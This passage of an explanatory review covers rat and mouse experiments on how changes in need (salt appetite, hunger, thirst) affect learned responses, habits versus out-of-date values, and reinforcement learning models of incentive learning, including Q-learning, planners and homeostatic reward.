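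Psychologists call this an irrelevant incentive effect, because salt was irrelevant to the rats' needs when they learned about it. It seems to directly contradict the incentive learning experiments. These rats had drunk the solution only when thirsty, yet they worked harder for it as soon as they needed salt.

The Pavlovian explanation is that the lever and the chamber had become signals for a salty taste during training, and the new need made those signals exciting. The rats pressed because of this excitement, not because they expected pressing to produce salt. As evidence, Burton and Balleine cite Dickinson and Nicholas (1983), in which stimuli that rats had learned to associate with a salty solution while thirsty later increased their responding when they needed salt.

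Burton and Balleine cite a similar result for hunger and thirst. A signal for a nourishing drink, which rats had learned about while hungry, increased their responding when they were thirsty. The same change of need did not affect how Dickinson and Dawson's rats chose between two actions when they had not drunk the solution while thirsty. The change could therefore affect how strongly a signal excited the rats without affecting their preference between actions.

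This explanation can fit almost any result from a single lever, which is its weakness. If rats press more straight away, one can say that the lever acted as a signal, and if they do not, that they were relying on what they had learned about the value of salt. To separate the two, an experimenter has to remove either the signal or the action.

### A signal for something disgusting

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave 12 rats salt water without requiring any action from them. These rats also saw a metal lever, but pressing it had no effect. The lever slid out of the wall together with a sound, and salt water then flowed into the rat's mouth through a small implanted tube. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* gives the delay between the lever's appearance and the salt water as eight seconds.

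The salt water was about three times as salty as the sea. Rats will not normally drink water this salty, so the researchers needed the tube. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by sucrose, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sucrose lever and turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

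After at least 50 pairings of each signal with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt. The next day, the levers appeared but no liquid followed. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They moved it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sucrose lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

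The rats had never needed salt before, and their only experience of this salt water had been unpleasant. A value learned from that experience would have kept them away from the lever. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever came before a very salty taste with their present need for salt.

Later the same day, the researchers again gave the rats salt water after the lever. The rats licked their lips and paws, as rats do after a pleasant taste, about 40 times as often as they had on any earlier day. But this experience did not make the lever any more attractive than it had already become, so the rats evidently had not needed to taste the salt first.

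Robinson and Berridge tested the rats again several days later, when they no longer needed salt. The salt lever had lost most of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the very salty water since the day they needed it. This is weaker evidence that need acts directly, because the rats could drink a less salty solution while they recovered. They drank less and less of it, and may have learned from drinking it that salt was no longer so good.

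The experiment has other limits. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sucrose lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive. Salt may also be a special case, because a shortage of it can be fatal and an animal that has to discover by chance that salt helps may die first. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of elephants in Kenya that follow the smell of smoke to a volcano where they have previously chewed salty rocks.

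However, a new need for salt does not change all behaviour at once. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats that newly needed salt did not choose actions that had produced it until they had tasted it in that state. In those experiments the rats had to rely on their memory of what each action was worth. If salt were an exception to incentive learning, these rats should have adjusted without tasting it. Whether the rat is responding to a signal or choosing an action therefore seems to matter more than whether the reward is salt or food. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* attributes the contrast instead to how soon the animal expects the taste.

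Rats also adjust at once when they choose where to spend time. In an experiment by Perks and Clifton (1996), which Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe, rats learned that one place went with food and another with fluid. They later preferred the food place when hungry and the fluid place when thirsty, whether or not they had consumed the food or fluid in that state before. Perks and Clifton also found that pairing sucrose with illness weakened rats' preference for a place associated with sucrose, even if the rats had not tasted it again. These results fit the Pavlovian explanation, because a place can act as a signal, as a lever can. But going to a place is also an action, and the experiments did not separate these two roles.

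### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, call the pull of a signal "wanting", with quotation marks because they mean something narrower than the ordinary word. A person who wants a holiday has some idea of what it will be like and may plan for it. A rat "wants" something, in this sense, when a signal for it grabs the rat's attention and draws the rat towards it. They call the pleasure of tasting something "liking", and measure it in rats by movements of the face, tongue and paws.

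Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine is responsible for "wanting" but not for "liking" or learning what is pleasant. The 2011 experiment with flupenthixol is consistent with this: the drug stopped a signal for sucrose from making rats press more but did not stop them from learning the sucrose's new value.

In the salt experiment, "wanting" came before any new "liking" of the salt itself. The rats rushed to the lever on its first appearance, when the salt water had only ever tasted disgusting to them. But they did show some "liking". Towards the end of the signal, more than 80 percent of the rats made the movements that go with a pleasant taste, although their mouths were empty. Their expectation of salt may have become pleasant at the same time as the lever became attractive.

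Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain recalculates the strength of "wanting" each time the animal meets a signal, based on what the signal predicts and the brain's current state. Incentive value, in Dickinson and Balleine's sense, is stored. The rat can use this stored value to choose an action when no signal for the reward is near, but the value may be out of date.

The researchers looked for signs of this in the brains of 21 other rats by measuring Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Rats that saw the salt lever while they needed salt had far more Fos in the nucleus accumbens than rats in a normal state, up to 1,700 percent more in one part. A need for salt without the lever produced smaller increases, in fewer areas. These results are consistent with signal and need working together, but the 21 rats were divided among four conditions, so each group was very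 small.

Signals for food can keep much of their influence after the need has gone. Sommer and colleagues taught rats that one sound meant pellets and another meant sucrose. When a rat hears such a sound, it tends to press the lever that has produced the same food. Shortly before a test, the researchers let the rats eat as much of one food as they wanted. Magazine visits between sounds fell from 2.7 a minute to 0.8, and the rats pressed less overall, but they still favoured the lever that matched the sound. The sounds' effect on lever choice was somewhat smaller than before but still large.

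A signal for food therefore seems to have at least two effects. It makes a rat more eager, which depends strongly on present need, and it brings a particular food to mind, which depends much less on need. So not every Pavlovian effect changes as soon as need does. Sommer and colleagues note that signals for food can also encourage people to eat after they are full.

### How hunger changes the response to a signal

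Recent work shows how specific the effect of need on dopamine neurons can be. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to respond to two tones. After one tone, a mouse had five seconds to poke its nose into a port for a food pellet, and after the other it had five seconds to poke a different port for water.

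Hungry mice earned the reward on 68 percent of food trials and 29 percent of water trials. Thirsty mice earned it on 28 percent of food trials and 70 percent of water trials. The researchers simultaneously recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. The neurons responded to both tones, but when the mice were hungry, the response to the food tone was about 1.6 times as large as the response to the water tone. When the mice were thirsty, the response to the water tone was about 1.9 times as large as the response to the food tone.

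Mamaligas and colleagues found that most of the individual dopamine neurons they recorded responded to both the food tone and the water tone, 72 percent in hungry mice and 62 percent in thirsty mice. They did not find separate groups of neurons for food and water, each controlled by its own need. If hunger simply made these neurons more excitable, it should also have increased their response to the water tone, but it did not. The researchers therefore think that hunger acts earlier, on the information about food that reaches the dopamine neurons.

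They also used a drug to create hunger artificially by activating neurons in the hypothalamus that are normally active when an animal needs food. Mice that had eaten as much as they wanted then earned the reward on 65 percent of food trials, compared with 22 percent without the drug. Their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the food tone than those of naturally hungry mice, while the response to the water tone did not change. Activating the hunger neurons was therefore enough to produce the effect without a shortage of food.

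This is a plausible mechanism for the immediate effect of need on signals, but the experiment did not test whether the effect requires experience. The mice had learned the task while mildly short of both food and water, so they had already eaten the pellets when hungry and drunk the water when thirsty. They also received food and water during the tests. A stricter test would follow Robinson and Berridge by recording the neurons' first response to a signal when the animal has a need it has never had before.

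## Is persistence after satiety a habit or an out-of-date value?

A rat that learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry, and still presses at the same rate when full, may have formed a habit or may be relying on an out-of-date value. An extinction test alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Letting the rat eat the pellets while it is full, with the lever out of reach, should reduce its later pressing only if the value was out of date.

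Training two actions with different outcomes makes it easier to tell a habit from an out-of-date value. Suppose a rat has pressed a lever for pellets and pulled a chain for sucrose, and then tastes only the sucrose while full. If the rat was acting on out-of-date values, it should now pull the chain less but press the lever as before. If both actions are habits, tasting the sucrose should not make it favour either one.

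| Observation in a full rat | Habit | Out-of-date value |
|---|---|---|
| Test after re-exposure to the pellets | Pressing stays the same | Pressing falls |
| Two actions, with re-exposure to only one of the outcomes | No shift between the actions | The action that earned the re-exposed outcome falls |
| Brief training | Persistence is unlikely, because a habit has had little time to form | Persistence is likely, and re-exposure removes it |
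| Extended training | Persistence is likely, and re-exposure does not remove it | Persistence is likely, and re-exposure still removes it |

The table describes cases in which either a habit or a goal-directed process controls pressing alone. If both contribute to each press, as Perez and Dickinson propose, re-exposure should reduce pressing without stopping it.

The test with two actions is the most informative, but it is hard to use on the rats most likely to have habits, because giving rats a choice of actions tends to prevent habits from forming. The remaining ways to tell a habit from an out-of-date value are re-exposure and the amount of training.

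### Re-exposure after extended training

Dickinson, Balleine, Watt, Gonzalez and Boakes combined these two methods in the three experiments of their 1995 paper. Their rats learned to press a lever for pellets while hungry, and some had much more training than others.

In the first experiment, rats with limited training behaved as Balleine's had in 1992. When they were no longer hungry, they pressed less than hungry rats only if they had eaten the pellets in that state between training and the test. After extended training, eating the pellets in that state did not affect how much the rats pressed.

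After limited training, the rats seemed to be relying on an out-of-date value, which re-exposure corrected. After extended training, correcting the value no longer changed their behavior, which seems to have become a habit. This is what one would expect from Adams's original overtraining result, although others have had trouble repeating it.

But a rat with more training has both pressed the lever more often and eaten more pellets while hungry. The second experiment separated these two effects and found that the extra pellets, not the extra lever pressing, had made the rats resistant to re-exposure.

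Habit does not easily explain this. A habit grows stronger when a reward follows the response, so its strength should depend on how often the rat has pressed and been rewarded. Simply eating more pellets while hungry should not make pressing more habitual. But it could make the rat more certain that pellets are worth having, so that eating a few on a full stomach would do little to change that belief.

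In the third experiment, overtrained rats got more re-exposure to the pellets, and this time they pressed less when they were not hungry. No amount of re-exposure should have reduced purely habitual pressing, so at least part of their pressing must still have depended on what the pellets were worth to them.

### How much experience does it take to change a value?

One way to picture these results is that the rat averages its experience of every pellet it has eaten. If it has eaten 50 pellets while hungry, another 50 eaten while full would make up half of the average. If it has eaten 450 while hungry, 50 eaten while full would make up only a tenth, so it would need to eat many more while full to bring the average down as far.

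The thirst experiment by Lopez and colleagues suggests that rats keep a separate value for each state, so a simple average cannot be the full explanation. If rats also kept separate values for hunger and fullness, eating pellets while hungry would not make it harder for them to learn what pellets are worth when full.

The two findings may be compatible if rats need experience to distinguish deprivation from satiety. Before training, the rats in the thirst experiment had spent six days alternating between thirst and free access to water, which may have helped them tell the two apart. A rat that has been hungry throughout long training may at first still apply the value it learned then when it is no longer hungry. The 1995 experiments did not test this explanation.

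Whatever the reason, the results weaken the usual conclusion that overtrained rats that ignore a change in the value of their food have formed a habit. Longer training almost always means more rewards, and the treatment that lowers the food's value may be too weak to outweigh that earlier experience. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give overtrained rats more re-exposure than briefly trained ones, or give both groups the same number of pellets and vary only how many they earned by pressing.

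The number of rewards also mattered in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, at least for rats that earned them at a high rate. This could be because a well-established value is slow to change, but that does not easily explain why rats that earned just as many rewards at a low rate still responded to devaluation. The rate of reward seems to have had its own effect.

The problem is less serious when experimenters devalue food by pairing it repeatedly with illness. If the rats then refuse to eat the food, its value has clearly fallen, even if they enjoyed it many times before. If these rats still press the lever steadily, that is better evidence of a habit than steady pressing by rats that have eaten only a few pellets while full.

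Brain damage provides further evidence that some overtrained rats have habits. Overtrained rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex still respond to devaluation, while undamaged rats with the same training do not. It is not obvious why the damage would have this effect if overtraining only made a food's value harder to change, unless the infralimbic cortex also slows the learning of new values. So although the 1995 results show that resistance to a fixed amount of re-exposure is not enough to identify a habit, they do not rule out that overtraining can produce one.

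### Can satiety weaken a habit directly?

Being full may itself affect a habit, although the comparison so far has assumed that it does not. According to Niv and colleagues, the overtrained rats in the 1995 study pressed somewhat less when full than when hungry, whether or not they had previously eaten the pellets while full. Moderately trained rats slowed down only if they had previously eaten the pellets while full.

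Burton and Balleine argue that habits, unlike goal-directed actions, do not depend on the value that an animal learns by eating the food. They suggest that a change of need acts on habits directly, much as it acts on some Pavlovian responses.

If they are right, feeding a rat could weaken a habit immediately and leave a goal-directed action unchanged. People tend to expect the opposite, that a habit will continue after the need is met. A rat that keeps pressing at full speed after a meal might then be more goal-directed than one that slows down. But an immediate drop in pressing would not prove that the rat had a habit, because actions performed just before the reward arrives can also change immediately.

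### Choosing an action and choosing a speed

In *A normative perspective on motivation*, Niv, Joel and Dayan suggest why need might affect habits. They distinguish between two effects of hunger. It can direct an animal towards actions that produce food, and it can energise whatever the animal does. They propose that, in a state the animal did not experience during training, need can energise a habit but cannot direct it towards a more useful outcome.

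*Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic* (Niv, 2007) illustrates the two effects with a simulated rat that can press a lever for cheese, pull a chain for water or groom itself. When the rat gets hungrier, it presses the lever more often and does the other two things less often. But it also performs all three actions faster, including the two unrelated to food.

This happens because a hungry animal loses more by being slow. Acting quickly takes more effort, but acting slowly delays every later reward as well as the next one. The loss from delay therefore depends on how much reward, minus effort, the animal expects to obtain per minute. Hunger increases that amount by making each pellet worth more.

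A simple version of the trade-off shows how this works. Suppose that an action taking time *t* has an effort cost of *c*/*t*, and that each unit of time is worth *R* to the animal. The total cost is

*c*/*t* + *Rt*,

which is lowest when *t* = √(*c*/*R*). If hunger makes the animal's time four times as valuable, its best choice is to take half as long over each action. The value of time is the same whatever the animal is doing, which is why hunger speeds up grooming as well as lever pressing. Niv suggests that the background level of dopamine in the brain tracks this value, since drugs that raise dopamine tend to make animals respond faster in general.

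In this model, a habitual animal stores how good each action has been but not which reward it produced. It therefore cannot work out that a drink has become more useful than food. Niv predicts that a rat trained extensively while hungry to press one lever for food and another for water will still mostly press the food lever when thirsty. The rat would have to learn new values for the two actions before its preference changed.

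Plain water would be a good reward for testing this. A laboratory rat has drunk water many times while thirsty, so a goal-directed rat should already know water's value in that state and switch to the water lever at once. A continued preference for the food lever would then suggest habit rather than an out-of-date value. This test is difficult because training with two levers tends to keep rats goal-directed.

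One of the main findings about incentive learning is hard to reconcile with the model. Niv expects need to energise both habits and goal-directed actions, so a fed rat should slow down after brief training too, even if it has never eaten the pellets when full, but Balleine's fed rats did not. These rats could have judged the value of their time from the pellets' old value, but it would then be unclear why overtrained rats did not do the same. Burton and Balleine's claim that need directly affects only habits fits this difference between briefly trained and overtrained rats better.

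### Making overtrained rats thirsty

A hungry rat that becomes full may press less for several reasons, so the drop in pressing does not show how need affects a habit. Satiety may reduce the rat's general drive, as Hull thought. It may also change the situation that triggers the habit, because hunger was part of that situation during training. Or it may make food in particular less attractive. Niv and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by making overtrained rats thirsty instead of full.

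In the first experiment, 13 hungry rats learned to press a single lever for sucrose solution, in most cases over 15 sessions. The rats then spent three 20-minute sessions in the chamber without the lever or any sucrose, to reduce any excitement the chamber produced. For the test, the experimenters made seven rats thirsty and six hungry again. All of them had free food and water for a day beforehand, so that the thirsty rats would not also be hungry.

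In a 15-minute test without reward, the thirsty rats pressed less than the hungry ones, relative to their own rates at the end of training. They did not visit the magazine more often instead. When both groups then had free access to sucrose, they drank similar amounts, so the thirsty rats had not lost interest in the reward. The researchers concluded that pressing had weakened because thirst felt different from the hunger during training.

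The second experiment used 19 rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty during training. Some worked for sucrose pellets and others for a solution containing about the same amount of sugar. The researchers then made ten rats thirsty. If need energises habits, the thirsty rats should have pressed more, whichever reward they had earned. If a change from the training conditions weakens habits, they should have pressed less. If thirst specifically made the solution more attractive, only the rats trained with the solution should have pressed more.

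Thirst had no reliable effect on pressing for either reward, even though thirsty rats drank more of the solution when it was freely available. Niv and colleagues suggest that thirst energised pressing but also changed the conditions in which the rats had learned it, and that these two effects cancelled out. This is possible, but the result would look the same if thirst had no effect at all. With only four or five rats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

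Neither experiment included a devaluation test to confirm that pressing had become a habit. The rats also had no chance to drink the solution while thirsty before they were tested, so a goal-directed rat might not have known that thirst made the solution more valuable. The lack of extra pressing for the solution is therefore consistent with either a habit or an out-of-date value.

Niv and colleagues reply that re-exposure does not affect overtrained behaviour, and cite the 1995 paper in support. In that paper's third experiment, however, enough re-exposure did affect it. Niv and colleagues also point out, more convincingly, that in earlier studies moderately trained rats without re-exposure did not slow down when their need changed, so an out-of-date value does not explain why the thirsty rats in the first experiment pressed less. A group with brief training in the same experiment would have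 strengthened this comparison.

### Fitting the 1995 results together

The overtrained rats in 1995 pressed somewhat less when full, even without re-exposure. Satiety may have weakened the habit directly, or the conditions that triggered the habit may have changed. The effect could also be Pavlovian. Rats with extended training had eaten more pellets in the chamber, so the chamber may have become a stronger signal for food, and such a signal can excite a rat less when it is full.

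None of these explanations accounts for the third experiment, in which more re-exposure to the pellets reduced pressing further. Re-exposure could have had this effect only if some of the pressing was goal-directed. Most plausibly, satiety weakened the habitual part of the pressing at once, while the goal-directed part changed only after the rats had eaten enough pellets to learn a lower value for them.

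Such a mixture could fit many results, but it predicts that overtrained rats' pressing should fall with repeated re-exposure and then level off, because the habit would remain after the value had fallen as far as it could. Making the pellets aversive through illness should then reduce pressing very little. If an out-of-date value were the only reason the rats kept pressing, enough re-exposure should bring their pressing down to the level of briefly trained rats, and an aversion to the pellets should reduce it further.

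## How can a formal model produce a value that lags behind a need?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how to learn from reward. Its models describe an agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, whose actions move it from one situation to another. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to choose the actions that earn the largest total. The modeler must specify what the agent stores and which experiences change it, and a habit differs from an out-of-date value in both respects.

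The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is the total reward the agent can expect to follow:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the average of *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes next, but as 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

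### Storing a value or calculating it

An agent can find these values in two ways. A model-free agent stores a number for each action and corrects it after each experience. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the best-known rule for doing this, called Q-learning:

*δ* = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *ηδ*

The prediction error *δ* is the difference between what the agent got and what it expected. What it got includes the reward *r* and the stored value of the best action in the new situation *s*′. The learning rate *η* is the fraction of the error that the agent adds to its estimate each time. If the stored value is 5, the reward is 10, no further reward follows and *η* is 0.1, the error is 5 and the new value is 5.5.

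A model-based agent, or planner, stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when it has to choose. If only one step is involved, the calculation is

*Q*(press) = sum over outcomes of *P*(outcome, given a press) × *V*(outcome).

For longer sequences, the planner repeats the calculation for each situation that might follow, much as a chess player looks several moves ahead.

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), attributed habits to stored values and goal-directed actions to values calculated at each decision. A stored action value is a single number that doesn't record which food the action earned, so making the food unpleasant doesn't change that value. A planner that assigns the food a lower value presses the lever less at its next decision.

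Daw and colleagues also proposed a rule for deciding which system controls an action. Each system estimates the uncertainty of the values it computes, and the agent uses the values with less uncertainty. Early in training these are the planner's, because it can apply each new experience to every action at once. The stored value of a lever press improves more slowly because it depends on the stored value of going to the magazine, which is itself wrong at first. But Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of looking ahead adds some error, so with enough practice the stored value of an action far from the food becomes more reliable than the planner's estimate.

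In their simulations, extensive training shifted control of lever pressing from the planner to the stored values, but the planner still controlled magazine visits because these require looking one step less far ahead. When there were two actions and two foods, the agent had less experience of each, and the planner kept control of both actions. The model reproduces the effects of overtraining and of a choice of actions. It does not explain why interval schedules favour habits, and its designers acknowledged that Dickinson's account explains this better.

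### A learned value for each state

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide a planner's knowledge into three parts: which situation follows each action, which outcome each situation contains, and how desirable each outcome is. Most reinforcement learning models merge outcomes and their desirability into one reward function. Separating the two helps here because becoming full changes only how desirable the pellet is.

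A rat that always planned with the correct desirability of food for its current state would stop pressing as soon as it was full. Balleine's fed rats did not stop, even though they had learned that pressing produced pellets. Treating goal-directed action as planning therefore does not fully explain incentive learning. The planner also has to learn how desirable each outcome is in each state, and it may not have done so yet.

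One can write this as an estimate, *V̂*(*o*, *m*), of the value of outcome *o* in motivational state *m*. Each time the agent consumes the outcome, it moves the estimate towards the value *v* that it experiences:

*V̂*(*o*, *m*) ← *V̂*(*o*, *m*) + *α*[*v*(*o*, *m*) − *V̂*(*o*, *m*)]

where *α* is another learning rate. An agent that has never eaten pellets while full has no estimate for that state and must start from something. The experiments suggest that rats start from the value they learned in the other state.

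An example with invented numbers shows how the agents differ. A pellet is worth 10 to a hungry agent and 1 to a full one. Half of all presses produce a pellet. The effort of pressing offsets 2 units of value, so an agent presses whenever it values a press at more than 2. Each agent learns to press while hungry, so it learns to value a press at 0.5 × 10 = 5. Once full, the agent faces the lever either before or after eating four pellets with no lever present. The learning rate *α* is 0.5.

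| Agent | Value of a press when hungry | When full, before tasting | When full, after four pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action value | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Planner with direct access to need | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planner with learned values | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |

Only the planner with learned values changes its behaviour after tasting the pellets. Its estimate of a pellet's value when full starts at 10 and falls to 5.5 after one pellet, 3.25 after two, 2.1 after three and 1.6 after four. A press is worth half as much as a pellet, so after the second pellet its value no longer outweighs the effort of pressing. The planner's estimate of a pellet's value when hungry stays at 10, so it will press again as soon as it is hungry. An agent that has eaten pellets only when full makes the opposite mistake and values a press at only 0.5 when hungry, until it eats a pellet while hungry.

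The agent with stored action values could not learn about pressing from pellets it eats without a lever, even if it treated hunger as part of the situation. It could store one value for pressing when hungry and another for pressing when full, but it would have to press while full to learn the second. Rats do learn from pellets eaten without a lever, so they must store the value of the food separately from the value of the action.

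If the lever delivers pellets again while the agents are full, both agents that were still pressing slow down. The planner with learned values does so after about two pellets, or four presses, while the agent with stored action values takes about eleven presses at a learning rate of 0.1. A gradual decline in pressing during a rewarded session is therefore compatible with either kind of persistence.

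An agent can also match the behavior of the planner with learned values without looking ahead. It can store how often each outcome follows an action, which computer scientists call a successor representation, and multiply this by the outcome's learned value. In the example, it would store 0.5 pellets per press and make the same errors and corrections as the planner. Carvalho and colleagues describe this method as a compromise between the flexibility of planning and the speed of storage. It adapts immediately to a new outcome value, but not to a change in what actions lead to, such as a blocked path in a maze. Devaluation experiments change only the outcome's value, so researchers cannot use them to determine whether a rat is planning or using stored predictions.

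### Could the persistence be a habit after all?

Daw, Niv and Dayan explained incentive learning differently. In their account, the planner lowers the value of a pellet as soon as the rat is full, but this new value is uncertain because the rat has never eaten a pellet while full. The habit system's stored value for pressing remains as high and as certain as before. The system with the more certain value controls behavior, so the rat keeps pressing out of habit. Eating the pellets while full makes the planner's value more certain, and the planner regains control.

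In the example, the planner already values a press at 0.5 before the rat tastes anything, but the rat acts on the stored value of 5. If this is right, the fed rats in the incentive learning experiments were pressing out of habit, and eating the pellets changed which system controlled their behavior.

The proposal would explain why an action just before the reward changes at once while an earlier one does not. The planner's estimates are most certain for actions close to the reward, so it still controls those actions when the pellet's value becomes somewhat more uncertain. Daw and colleagues therefore do not need a separate Pavlovian system to explain the difference. They also suggest testing the proposal by damaging the brain's habit system. If a habit keeps the fed rat pressing, the damage should make it stop at once, without tasting the pellets. The standard theory predicts that the damage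 would make no difference.

Experiments with drugs count against Daw and colleagues' proposal that re-exposure matters because it reduces uncertainty, not because it changes the estimated value. In Balleine, Garner and Dickinson's experiment with an anti-nausea drug, tasting the two solutions again should have made the rats about equally certain of both. But the rats favoured the action that had earned the solution they tasted again under the drug, so tasting must have changed the values themselves.

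Dickinson and Dawson's results are also hard for this account to explain. The planner should be most likely to keep control when there are two actions with two different rewards, yet their rats still needed to taste the rewards while thirsty. Uncertainty may still affect which system controls an action, but it does not seem to be the main reason that tasting matters.

### Reward as a step towards a bodily set point

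The example simply assumed that a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat and 1 to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive such numbers from the state of the body. They describe that state as a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point. Drive is a measure of how far the body is from its set points:

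*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*hᵢ** − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

where *hᵢ* is the present level of each quantity and *hᵢ** is its set point. The reward for an outcome that changes the body by *K* is the amount by which it reduces drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

The constants *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises. If *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and food is the only need, drive is the square of the shortfall. Suppose each pellet makes up one unit. As in the worked example, a rat that is 5.5 units short gets a reward of 5.5² − 4.5² = 10 from a pellet, and a rat that is one unit short gets 1² − 0² = 1. A rat already at its set point gets −1, because the pellet takes it one unit past that point.

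The theory revives Hull's idea that relieving a need is what rewards an animal. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if the agent discounts the future, collecting the most reward and staying closest to the set points require the same behaviour. Writing *D*₀ for the initial drive and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on for later levels, the discounted total of rewards is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + *γ*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + …).

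The agent cannot change *D*₀, so it maximizes its total reward by keeping later drive as low as possible. Without discounting, *γ* is 1 and the last term disappears. The total then depends only on the body's initial and final states, so an agent could come close to starvation in between without reducing its total reward.

Hull's version had trouble explaining why food delivered into the blood is not rewarding, although it relieves hunger. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal uses taste to estimate a food's effect on its body, and that this estimate determines the reward. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and into the stomach for the other. Only the animals that received water in the mouth learned to peck the yellow key. In related tests,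 the total amount of water determined when animals stopped, whichever way it reached the stomach.

This fits well with incentive learning, in which a rat has to taste a food to learn its value. The equations give the value *v* that the rat experiences when it eats, but why its behaviour lags behind its needs depends on how the agent uses the reward.

In the model-free version, the agent stores the rewards that its actions have earned, which makes pressing a habit. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a model-based version, in which the agent learns which taste each action will produce and calculates the reward from the expected taste and the present state of its body. Before eating a pellet, a full rat would calculate that it is worth 1 and stop pressing at once, like the planner with direct access to need. To reproduce the fed rats' persistence, the agent would have to store the values it experiences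 when eating and plan with those instead.

In this theory, a full animal could also keep working for food without relying on a habit or an out-of-date value. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding to its reward a bonus that does not depend on need. If the bonus is 3, a pellet that would be worth −1 at the set point is worth 2. Tasting the food again will not put the rat off, because it is still rewarding. In their simulations, agents with access to such food settled above their set point.

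### Letting need act directly on some responses

To explain the whole pattern, a model must let a change in need affect some responses immediately and others only after the rat tastes the food in its new state. Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001) gave an early version with two ways of evaluating what is about to happen. One is innate and depends on present need, and the other is learned. The innate evaluation applies to a signal once the signal is linked to the food it predicts, and the link is stronger when the food follows sooner. A change in hunger therefore has a larger immediate effect close to the food.

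In Dayan's model, the agent chooses between actions using each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent usually gets in that situation. Part of the advantage comes from a successor representation combined with the learned value of the reward, and this part changes when the animal tastes the reward again. As the agent comes to choose the best action every time, that action's advantage falls to zero because it is no longer better than usual. The value of the situation then drives the response, and part of that value comes from the innate evaluator.

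The model therefore predicts that re-exposure matters during a middle stage of training, and that need acts directly on a well-practised response. According to Niv and colleagues, Dayan and Balleine supported the second prediction in a 2002 paper. That prediction agrees with the finding that overtrained rats pressed somewhat less when full, whether or not they had eaten the pellets while full. But Dayan had not yet worked out how an action turns into a habit in the model.

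A stored value can also respond to need without any planning. In Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), *Reward Bases*, the agent stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights it by the present need:

*V* = *m*(food) × *V*(food) + *m*(water) × *V*(water) + …

When hunger falls, the weight on food falls, and so does the total, even if the agent has not eaten anything or worked out what its actions lead to. Stored values therefore lag behind need only if the agent has already combined the kind of reward and the need into a single number. For an ordinary lever press after brief training, this model makes the same wrong prediction as the planner with direct access to need. It is more promising as an account of signals and perhaps of habits.

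Millidge and colleagues looked for supporting evidence in recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to the juice pictures and others to the banana pictures. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from so few cells in one animal. Mamaligas and colleagues found that most dopamine neurons in their mice responded to signals for both food and water, so any such specialisation must be partial.

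### Can a Pavlovian response use a model?

The salt experiment is hard to reconcile with many researchers' earlier assumption that Pavlovian responses depend only on stored values, because the lever had only ever come before a disgusting taste. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, propose that a signal can also bring to mind the particular outcome it predicts, which the brain then evaluates according to the body's present state. They call this model-based, even though the rat is not choosing an action for its consequences.

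In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues give a mathematical account of how signals become attractive. They note that stored values and model-based predictions both often rest on the assumption that a reward will be as good as it was before. Their model is meant to calculate how attractive a signal will be in a bodily state the animal has never experienced. As Keramati and Gutkin describe it, the animal learns a signal's value as though in a standard state, then multiplies that value by a factor that depends on its current state.

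Dopamine recordings do not clearly fit either category. Daw, Niv and Dayan predicted in their chapter that, because an animal's dopamine response to a food signal reflects stored values, feeding the animal would leave that response unchanged, though it might change the response to the food itself. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*. They trained hungry rats with a tone that came before a food pellet, then let them eat for half an hour. The next time the rats heard the tone, it produced less dopamine release, even though no more pellets had followed it yet. The pellets produced as much as before.

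An immediate drop looks model-based, but it was about the same size whether the rats had filled up on the pellets or on their ordinary food. A detailed model of the outcome should have produced a larger drop after the pellets, since the rats would have tired of the pellets' taste. When the tone and pellets were paired again, the response to the tone soon returned to its old level, although the rats were still full. Robke and colleagues conclude that dopamine release may combine both mechanisms or may not fit the two categories.

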